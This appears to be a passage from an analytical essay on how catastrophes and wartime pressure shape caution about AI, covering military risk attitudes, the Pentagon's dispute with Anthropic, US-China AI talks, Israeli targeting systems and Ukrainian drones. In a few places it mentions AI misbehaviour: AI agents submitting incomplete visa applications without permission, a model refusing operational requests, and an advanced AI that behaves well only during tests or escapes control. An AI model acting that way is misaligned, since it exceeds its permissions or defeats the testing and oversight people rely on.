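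OscarD also considers what would happen if democracy disappeared and had to begin again. With help from Claude, an AI model, OscarD compiled a list of 74 major civilisations and counted about four independent origins of democracy, in ancient Greece, ancient India, and the Iroquois and Tlaxcala societies of the Americas. If each of 36 new societies had a 4 in 74 chance of becoming democratic, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86 percent. OscarD calls this weak evidence and checked only the doubtful cases by hand. A single democracy among the 36 societies would not control AI unless it became the strongest of them.

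### Where AI safety researchers live

People who already work on AI safety are among the most cautious of those with influence over AI, but there are few of them. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time, around 600 of them on technical problems. Several AI companies each employ more people than that.

The estimate does not cover where they live, but their employers are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. The Bay Area has Anthropic, OpenAI and several independent research groups, including METR and Redwood Research. London has Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Smaller groups work in Washington, Oxford, Cambridge, Beijing and elsewhere. London and Washington are capital cities, and the Bay Area has a nuclear weapons laboratory, ports and a large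 air base, so all three would be likely targets in a nuclear war.

Suppose half of the 1,100 safety researchers live in the Bay Area, a quarter in London and a quarter elsewhere, and that a war kills 80 percent of the people in the first two places and half of the people everywhere else. About 300 of the researchers would survive, or 27 percent, compared with 50 percent of people in the rest of the world. The shares are invented, but any large attack on these cities would have a similar effect. It would also kill many of the people who build AI, who work in the same cities and often for the same companies, so safety researchers could remain the same share of a much smaller field.

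AI safety researchers would probably lose influence even if their share of the population didn't shrink. Continuity plans protect officials and military commanders, and no published plan reserves bunker space for safety researchers. A government that restarted AI work would look first to people it already employed and trusted. Much of what safety researchers know is in published papers, but Beckstead, writing on the GiveWell blog, points out that science also depends on experienced researchers passing on unwritten knowledge. He worries that a catastrophe that hit the few regions strong in science could stall progress for decades, during which an authoritarian regime could take root.

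More AI safety researchers would survive a pandemic than a nuclear war. Most can work from home, unlike nurses, bus drivers and warehouse workers. In 2020, six Bay Area counties issued stay-at-home orders on 16 March, three days before the rest of California. Losing funding would be a greater threat to the researchers than the disease, since many independent groups depend on one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). If a pandemic wiped out its funds, surviving researchers might have to look for work at the companies or government agencies that were still hiring.

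## Do military and security officials weigh AI risk differently?

If safety researchers lost influence after a catastrophe and generals, defence ministers and intelligence chiefs gained it, the effect on AI would depend on how these officials judge its dangers. In the invented example of three groups sharing power, the result depended on how cautious security bodies were to begin with. Political scientists have argued for decades about how cautious they are, mostly without AI in mind. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington described professional officers as pessimists who expect plans to fail, want generous margins of safety and are slow to recommend war. Critics reply that armed forces train people to regard force as normal and to put winning first.

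### Armies, wars and accidents

Todd Sechser tested Huntington's view in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (2004) and found that countries with firmer civilian control of the armed forces started fewer military disputes. Jessica Weeks compared authoritarian governments between 1946 and 1999 in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). Civilian regimes whose senior figures could remove the leader, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, started disputes about as often as democracies. Military juntas started more, and so did dictators whom nobody could remove. Weeks thinks officers see force as an ordinary and effective tool, so a dictator who answers to generals faces less resistance to using it than one who answers to party officials.

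Countries with dangerous neighbours tend to have both powerful armies and more disputes, which may explain part of the pattern. Richard Betts also found, in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), that American generals were on the whole no keener than civilian advisers to enter a war, though they wanted to use more force once it had begun. The Cuban missile crisis was an exception. The Joint Chiefs of Staff urged Kennedy to bomb the island and then invade, but he chose a blockade. The Chiefs did not know that the Soviet forces there had roughly 100 short-range nuclear warheads.

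Starting a war is a different kind of risk from running a dangerous machine. Scott Sagan studied the second kind in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms rang at bases across the region, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring instead set off the klaxon that ordered pilots into the air. Crews were starting down the runway in nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer stopped them by driving toward them and flashing his headlights.

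Some of the accidents came from the safety measures. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968, one of the bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the station, commanders would have lost the radar and the bomber together, and it would have looked like a Soviet attack.

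Sagan had expected the record to support the theory that well-run organisations can make dangerous technology safe. He concluded that it better fitted the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are bound to happen in systems with many interacting parts and little time to correct a mistake. Sagan added that military organisations learn slowly from their accidents. Officers had careers to protect, commanders blamed the person at the controls, and secrecy kept outsiders from comparing incidents. Still, no accident caused a nuclear explosion, and it is hard to say how much of that was due to the officers' discipline and how much to luck.

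### A wartime approach in peacetime

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), sent his senior commanders an AI strategy. He described military AI as a race in which speed wins, and wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." (Department of War, 2026). He did not define "alignment", but its most natural meaning here is the one AI researchers use, the degree to which a system does what people intend.

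Hegseth wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. The armed forces were to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and a supplier's ability to meet that deadline became a primary criterion for buying. One of seven leading projects would develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for uses ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means finding and striking targets.

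No catastrophe preceded this strategy. Hegseth considered the prospect of a rival taking the lead reason enough to lower the requirements. The strategy is the clearest recent statement by a government that it should accept more risk from AI for the sake of speed. The Navy made the same trade-off in its own AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Daily users of the department's AI platform rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, though many used it for office work.

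*The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, published in Inkstick, criticizes the department for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. This is mostly fair, since Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast projects were deployed and no comparable reports on errors. But he also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions, and a tool that kept failing would presumably score badly.

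Parts of the armed forces have moved more carefully than the strategy suggests. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the Air Force's equipment, published a plan in November 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, the plan has four phases, and the command must meet set criteria before moving from one to the next. The command spends about six months on the first phase, listing its data, AI uses and gaps in oversight, and it still follows the department's 2021 responsible AI guidance. A lieutenant general signed the command's plan, while Hegseth, a former National Guard officer, signed the January memorandum as a civilian politician.

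### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic shows how officials responded to a specific limit on AI use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that nobody would use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted access for every lawful purpose. Its spokesman said in February 2026 that it had no interest in either use but would not let a company set the terms.

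In March, after the talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the department's supply chain under two laws, which let him bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "illegal and baseless" and as retaliation for the company's public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

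The Department of War's lawyers presented its case as one about safety. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. They offered evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The majority thought the concern reasonable and did not require hostile intent by the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority attributed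 the exclusion to Anthropic's rejection of a contract term, not to its views on AI safety.

Anthropic said it feared a system that would kill or spy without enough human judgement, and the department said it feared one that would stop working when soldiers depended on it. Both can happen. An officer whose unit is under fire has good reason to care more about the second danger, but a tool that never refuses removes one of the checks on a bad order.

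The armed forces kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This weakens the department's argument a little, because commanders evidently did not think Claude too unreliable to use in a war. They may, however, have had no ready replacement.

In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The same day Emil Michael, the department's under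 secretary for research, told CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk.

Courts open to the public decided all this, and one ruled against the government. Under emergency rule, a company in Anthropic's position might have had to choose between obeying an order and losing control of its model.

### Where armed forces have been careful

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 and reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for over three decades, personally interviewed the officers who applied to join. He made crews report even minor faults to his headquarters and gave his engineers the authority to keep a ship in port. His successors serve eight-year terms, much longer than most admirals stay in a post, so they have to deal with the results of their own decisions.

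Even the Navy's perfect record is limited proof of safety. When nothing has gone wrong in *N* trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*N* with 95 percent confidence. For 7,000 reactor-years without an accident, that limit is about one accident per 2,300 reactor-years. The Navy has nearly 100 reactors, so its record cannot rule out a true rate of about one accident every 23 years.

Other armed forces did much worse with the same technology. In July 1961 the reactor on the new Soviet submarine K-19 lost its cooling at sea, and eight of the men who improvised a repair died within weeks. Another Soviet submarine reactor exploded during refuelling in 1985 and killed ten people. In January 1961 an experimental US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed three men. All of these organisations had strict military discipline. The difference seems to lie in how much power the safety engineers had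 and how hard commanders pressed them to hurry. A government rebuilding after a war would press its engineers very hard to work quickly.

Nuclear weapons are also handled under careful rules. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or launch one alone, and electronic locks keep anyone without a code from arming many types of bomb. But the push for locks came largely from outside the armed forces. In 1960 members of Congress and a Los Alamos physicist, Harold Agnew, toured NATO bases and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a single young American sentry. Engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory developed the locks, and Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe in 1962. Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range missiles and bombers, worried that codes would delay a launch. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that the unlocking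 code for its Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros for years, though the Air Force denies this. Military care often depended on legislators or civilian engineers who had the right to inspect the weapons, and emergency rule would reduce their power.

The US Defense Department issued its rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued them in January 2023. Designers must let commanders "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Systems need realistic testing, and most weapons that would choose and attack targets without further human action need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive does not ban such weapons, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy, not a statute, a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements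 might be able to relax some of it. In 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing by about half.

### What officers think of the machines

People who have to rely on weapons often distrust new ones. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground and reported in *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019) that most preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone, especially when friendly soldiers were close to the target. The troops thought a pilot in the air would understand their situation better. Paul Lushenko (2023) surveyed officers at American war colleges and found little trust in AI-enabled weapons, although many still supported adopting them. Both surveys were small and dealt with weapons, so they offer little evidence about attitudes toward more general AI.

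The best-known case of such distrust occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and correctly reported a false alarm. His superiors later reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook.

But distrusting a weapon doesn't mean being willing to give up the advantage it offers. The officers Lushenko studied wanted the weapons despite their doubts. Soldiers will also distrust a system less as it improves, even though a more capable AI could be more dangerous if it escaped control.

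Chinese military writers have similar doubts. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles by defence experts in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the experts thought AI systems were not yet trustworthy enough for battle, and some worried that the systems could misjudge a situation and escalate a conflict. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) reported that some Chinese strategists expected combat eventually to move too fast for humans to follow. The Communist Party insists on absolute command of the army, so a weapon that nobody controls is a political danger to it as well as a technical one. But the army is investing heavily in what it calls intelligentised warfare, and journal articles are poor evidence of what it does in secret.

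### Leaders who have served

Many heads of government once served in the military. In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis studied leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found that those with military service but no combat experience were the most likely to start military disputes and wars. They suggest that service teaches people to see force as useful, while combat also teaches them the harm it does. Many former rebels had fought, yet were still inclined to take risks. Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz found in 2015 that former rebels were also more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

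American evidence points partly the other way. Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver's *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?* (2002) found that from 1816 to 1992, the United States started fewer disputes when more of its political leaders were veterans, but used more force when it did use it. Their count did not separate veterans who had seen combat from those who had not.

Combat experience isn't randomly assigned, so some of these differences may reflect the sort of person who volunteers or survives. Still, the main result resembles what Bernile and colleagues found among chief executives, who were boldest if they had experienced disaster but not the worst of it. A nuclear war might produce few veterans of ordinary combat and many people who had guarded depots, driven trucks and enforced rationing in uniform. If the pattern held, those who became leaders would tend to take the most risks, although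 their memories of the war itself might outweigh that effect.

### Which dangers officials watch

In October 2026 President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now officially calls super intelligence. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its three vice chairs include Emil Michael. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Among other things, it will consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards.

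A security body thus leads the government's work on AI in peacetime, although several of the people in charge came from other fields. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and has cited its approach to managing risk as a model. Michael was an executive at Uber.

Clayton talks most readily about rivals. After the first meeting in mid-October, he said the United States had to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Frudd's *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (2026). He said the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in the company's office proved why winning the race mattered. But he has also held companies responsible for AI agents that act without permission. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during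 tests, Clayton said the government had told the company to help those affected and keep it from happening again. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He added that the government should not hold developers back.

The table sets the dangers that American officials recognise beside what they did about each in 2026.

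| Danger | Official action |
|---|---|
| A system fails or refuses in battle | Excluded a supplier from military contracts |
| A rival steals the technology or catches up | Restricted exports of chips and remote access to them |
| Foreign states or criminals misuse AI | Set up a Justice Department task force to coordinate prosecutions |
| AI agents break into computer systems | Demanded repairs and began considering compulsory reports |
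| Advanced AI escapes human control | Commissioned a study and began talks with China |

The Justice Department's task force will also advise on ways to promote AI without burdensome regulation, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force ordered three studies from the president's science advisers, including the study of control, under the heading "model control and accountability". That heading could cover anything from a chatbot that ignores instructions to a system that no one can shut down.

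Officials have acted most forcefully on dangers with an identifiable opponent or an obvious failure, probably as much from habit as from ideology. Armed forces test a missile by firing it many times. By the 3/*N* rule, if 3,000 test launches all succeed, they can be fairly sure that it fails less than once in 1,000 launches. This method assumes that the tests resemble real use and that a failure leaves someone able to correct it. Neither assumption is safe for an advanced AI, which might behave well only during tests and might be impossible to recall after one serious failure. Security organisations are good at learning from repeated small failures, but they might not get a second chance to learn from a loss of control.

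### Promises between governments

Talks between the United States and China come closest to addressing the danger of losing control of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would compare ways of testing models before release and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. But Trump was reluctant that month to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

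Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, with Xi calling on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. President Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new promise, as Bessent describes it, extends to other major military operations.

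Human involvement would be hard to check. An officer who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds still counts as involved, and neither the US nor China has proposed inspecting the other's command systems. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

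A wider group of governments has held summits on responsible military AI since 2023, and the two leading powers have drifted away from it.

| Summit | Governments that endorsed its statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | about 60 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | about 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 present | no | no |

The statements were not binding, so refusing to sign one had little consequence and may have reflected irritation with the wording. Even so, when the two countries with the strongest AI decline a voluntary promise about human responsibility, they give up very little speed for very little added caution. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the position of governments to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants limits but fears being the only one to observe them. This is a situation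 effect, and it applies to elected ministers as well as generals.

### More careful than whom?

Companies have a mixed record too. Anthropic gave up military business that it estimated was worth billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), to keep two limits on the use of its model. It acted cautiously in this matter at least. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks broke down, and said that the agreement contained similar protections. Both companies were still competing to build stronger systems. Companies also have fewer ways than a navy to keep secrets, and more reason to fear lawsuits.

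Neither soldiers nor civilians are consistently more cautious. Elected leaders have sometimes restrained their generals, as Kennedy did over Cuba, and sometimes moved faster than their advisers wanted, as Truman did over the hydrogen bomb. In 2026 the pressure for speed in the American armed forces came mainly from civilians appointed by an elected president, while some of the most deliberate planning came from a uniformed command.

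Armed forces seem unusually careful when a danger is familiar, failures are visible and someone has the authority to stop the work. They seem less careful when the danger is a rival's lead. A single caution score hides this difference. If, in the invented example, security bodies scored 6 on preventing ordinary accidents, their rise to power would lift average caution from 6.1 to 6.9. If they scored 2 on holding back in a race, the same rise would lower the average from 5.3 to 4.5. A world run by such people might have fewer faulty systems and still be more likely to build one it could not control.

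The result also depends on whose power the military and security officials took. In the original example, they took power equally from firms and from civilian regulators and scientists, and average caution rose only if the officials scored above 4 beforehand. If they had taken it all from firms, which scored 5, the threshold would have been only 2.5. A military government that nationalised the AI companies but kept independent inspectors could therefore be more careful than the industry it replaced, though governments under emergency powers have usually found it easier to do without inspectors than engineers.

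## How have societies at war or in a pandemic used AI?

Israel's war in Gaza, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Covid-19 are the closest precedents for using AI in an emergency. Israeli intelligence officers used it to find people and buildings to bomb, Ukrainian engineers used it to guide drones whose radio links the enemy had jammed, and medical researchers tried to use it to detect Covid in lung scans. None of these tools could have escaped human control, and all three emergencies left governments, power grids and laboratories largely working. The question in these cases was therefore whether people would take the time to check a tool before relying on it, not whether they would give up an advantage to avert an AI disaster.

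### Israel's rules after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, the Israeli army's leaders let mid-ranking officers order air strikes on even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five deaths, and only rarely ten or more. On 8 October the army limited the number of civilians its strikes could endanger to 500 a day in total, and two days later it removed that limit.

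The loosening is well established. Kingsley and his colleagues reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). The army disputes what the number 20 meant. It says the figures determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive, according to GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026).

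A senior officer told the Times that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. This resembles securitization, but the audience was a handful of commanders, and the public learned of the order more than 14 months later.

AI became important because the army ran out of targets. It began the war with a "target bank" of people and places that analysts had already checked, and the air force used up much of it within days. The army had little information about ordinary fighters. Arab48's *سياسة النيران الإسرائيلية في حرب غزة* (2026), which summarises interviews in the newspaper Haaretz, reports that about a year before the war, military intelligence had recommended no longer tracking anyone below the rank of brigade commander. Senior officers thought the new fence and underground barrier made a large ground attack unlikely. One intelligence soldier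 said his unit started almost from zero on 7 October.

### How the targeting systems worked

Officers turned to two systems that the army already had. Habsora, or "the Gospel", suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use as targets, and Lavender suggests people. Targeting had already sped up before the war. The former army chief Aviv Kochavi said that in the Gaza operation of May 2021 the machine produced 100 targets in one day, compared with 50 a year in the past, according to GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). After 7 October the army used this faster targeting against far more people, under rules that tolerated far more civilian deaths.

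In the interview *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (2026), the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak say that Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and that officers choose the score above which a person counts as a target. They say it relies on positive-unlabelled learning, a method that learns from some known members and a large group of people whose status is unknown, and scores people by how closely they resemble the known members. An ordinary classifier would also learn from examples of non-members.

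Such a system can classify almost everyone correctly and still produce a list with many errors. Suppose 40,000 of two million people are fighters, and the system flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 36,000 fighters and 19,600 other people, so 35 percent of the list would be wrong. To reduce that share to 10 percent, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.2 percent of the others. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

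Officers could have caught mistakes by checking, but that takes time. In April 2024, the news site +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Careful officers sometimes traced the phones of a building's other residents, which could take more than an hour per target. At an hour each, all 37,000 would take about 18 years of full-time work.

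The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this account. The table compares what soldiers said in +972, the Times and the 2026 documentary *NAZA* with the IDF's replies in IDF (2024) and JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*.

| Point in dispute | What some soldiers say | What the army says |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | It often took seconds | An analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised officer must approve the target |
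| Being listed in Lavender | In some units this was enough to make a man a target | Lavender is a database that helps analysts, and a listing alone is never enough |
| Accuracy | An internal assessment found about one in ten identifications wrong | The tools make intelligence more accurate |
| Largest expected toll | Commanders approved risking 500 civilians for one target | It never planned or approved a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 |

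None of the soldiers' claims in the table has independent proof, but some have better evidence than others. Kingsley supports the first two. At least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied between units, and three said that some units treated a listing in Lavender as confirmation. The army told the Times that superiors would have overruled anyone who relied on Lavender alone. Both accounts could be partly true if the written procedure stayed in force but hurried units ignored it. The evidence for the error rate and the figure of 500 is much weaker.

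Each side has an interest in its version. Yuval Abraham, who reported the story and co-directed *NAZA*, says in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that his investigations aim to expose war crimes, and that he needs at least three sources for a claim when he has only testimony. The army objects that intelligence staff see only the early stages of approving a strike. An Israeli military source described five stages, including a legal review, in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. The film-makers say that some of their sources took part in final approvals. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has demanded the prosecution of the soldiers who spoke, which may deter others from coming forward.

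The method for estimating civilian deaths also saved time but made the estimates less accurate. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its level before the war. If phone use in a sector had fallen by half, officers typically assumed that half of the residents of any building there had left. But people in wartime crowd together in the buildings that still stand, and the method counted people whose phones had no power as having left. Senior American officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November 2023. According to 11 officers, the army rarely tried to count civilian deaths after a strike, so it had little way to learn how wrong the estimates were. The army says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

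### Why the safeguards weakened, and whether they returned

The generals who loosened the rules at 1 p.m. had been in charge the day before, so a change of leaders can't explain the order. Fear and anger seem more important. Five senior officers independently described the mood in the army with the same slang phrase for attacking without restraint. This fits the experiments after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which anger made people plan fewer precautions. Once the campaign had begun, there was also pressure from above. Five officers said the army encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day.

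The order also changed who made decisions, giving mid-ranking officers some that had belonged to their superiors. Veterans told Haaretz that reservists who had never worked in intelligence joined the search for targets, according to Common Dreams' *Post-10/7 Rules Allowed Hundreds of Civilian Deaths to Kill Single Hamas Member*. But inexperience is only part of the explanation, because most of the soldiers in *NAZA* served in prestigious intelligence units, its directors write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026). One of the directors told Reuters that some of the soldiers call themselves left-wing (Balmer 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*), so people whose politics suggested restraint also carried out the new policy.

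Some caution returned within weeks. In November 2023, amid protests abroad, the Israeli army began to save ammunition and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. At the end of 2024 the rules were still far looser than before the war. By September 2026 the Gaza health authorities had counted more than 73,000 deaths. The authorities do not separate civilians from fighters in their figures, and Israel says that Hamas uses civilians as shields.

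The Israeli army has kept the speed it gained and increased it. Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata*, summarising a Guardian report, describes a presentation in which the Israeli arms company Elbit said its Tzayad system had cut the time needed to deliver supporting fire from 40 to 50 minutes to between one and seven. The system had also logged 850,000 "real-time intelligence targets" by the end of 2025, which would be about 1,000 a day. Elbit then said that the number measured activity in the system, not enemy targets. A former Pentagon adviser on targeting said it was hard to assess even 50 targets a day properly.

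In November 2026 the Israeli army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, told brigade commanders that those who failed to make full use of AI would not succeed on the modern battlefield. The army listed shorter planning times for strikes among the benefits, according to Arutz Sheva's *מהתרעה על טילים ועד תכנון תקיפות*. In December he announced a new branch for AI and unmanned systems and warned that AI was helping Israel's enemies catch up (Weiss 2026, *IDF chief warns AI allowing Israel’s enemies to narrow the tech gap*). The attack had come after Israel trusted too much in a technical barrier, but the army responded by relying more on technology.

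### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine declared martial law on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded, and parliament repeatedly renewed it. Within two years, small drones steered by a pilot through a video link had become one of the war's main weapons. Both armies responded by jamming the radio signals, and pilots often lose the signal in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers.

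Engineers dealt with this by giving the drone a small computer and software that recognises shapes in the video. The pilot flies toward a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reports that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At 15 percent, an army needs on average almost seven drones for each hit, and at 75 percent it needs fewer than two. This improvement is especially useful to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy.

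AI-guided drones spread more slowly than we would expect from the numbers. Bondar estimates that Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them in 2024, less than half a percent of all the drones it bought. That year the Ukrainian and Russian armies also began to use drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so a pilot can steer the drone until it hits. Wartime pressure thus favoured any method that defeated jamming, including one that kept a human in control.

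Ukraine relaxed its rules on buying weapons much more than its rules on who chooses targets. A new weapon could once spend years in state trials before the army was allowed to buy it, but the government cut this to weeks for many drones. In April 2023 it opened Brave1, a state platform that gives weapons companies grants and helps them test products with soldiers. Combat units also earned points for filmed hits and could later exchange the points for equipment. This got useful weapons to the front quickly and let soldiers tell manufacturers what had failed. But combat testing is more likely to reveal a weak motor than a rare mistake in choosing a target, since a pilot who has lost the video link may never see what the drone hit.

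As a safeguard, a person usually selected the target, though there were reported exceptions. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had carried out a small number of attacks without a human operator. Soldiers also had reason to be careful because both armies used similar Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone could mistake its own side for the enemy. Ukraine therefore gave up little by having people choose targets while software was poor at telling friend from enemy. Its caution would be tested more strictly once software could do this better than a tired pilot.

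President Volodymyr Zelensky told the United Nations in September 2025 that the world needed rules on AI in weapons, and warned that drones would soon attack people without human involvement. Meanwhile, his government was paying companies to make drones more autonomous. These positions can be consistent, because a country under attack can want a general limit but be unable to risk adopting it first. This is the situation effect, and it is clearer in Ukraine than in Israel. New decision-makers played a smaller part. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had promoted drones as minister for digital transformation, became defence minister in January 2026, when the policy was already well established. The government did not bring back the slower trials during the first four years of the war.

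### Medical AI during Covid-19

In early 2020 many hospitals lacked Covid tests, and researchers hurried to build models that could diagnose the disease or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Laure Wynants and colleagues reviewed these models in the BMJ in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020), which they updated for two years. The first version covered 31 models and rated all of them at high risk of bias, which means they were probably less accurate than their developers reported.

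The last update, in 2022, assessed 606 new prognostic models and fresh tests of existing ones.

| Risk of bias | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 545 | 90% |
| Unclear | 32 | 5% |
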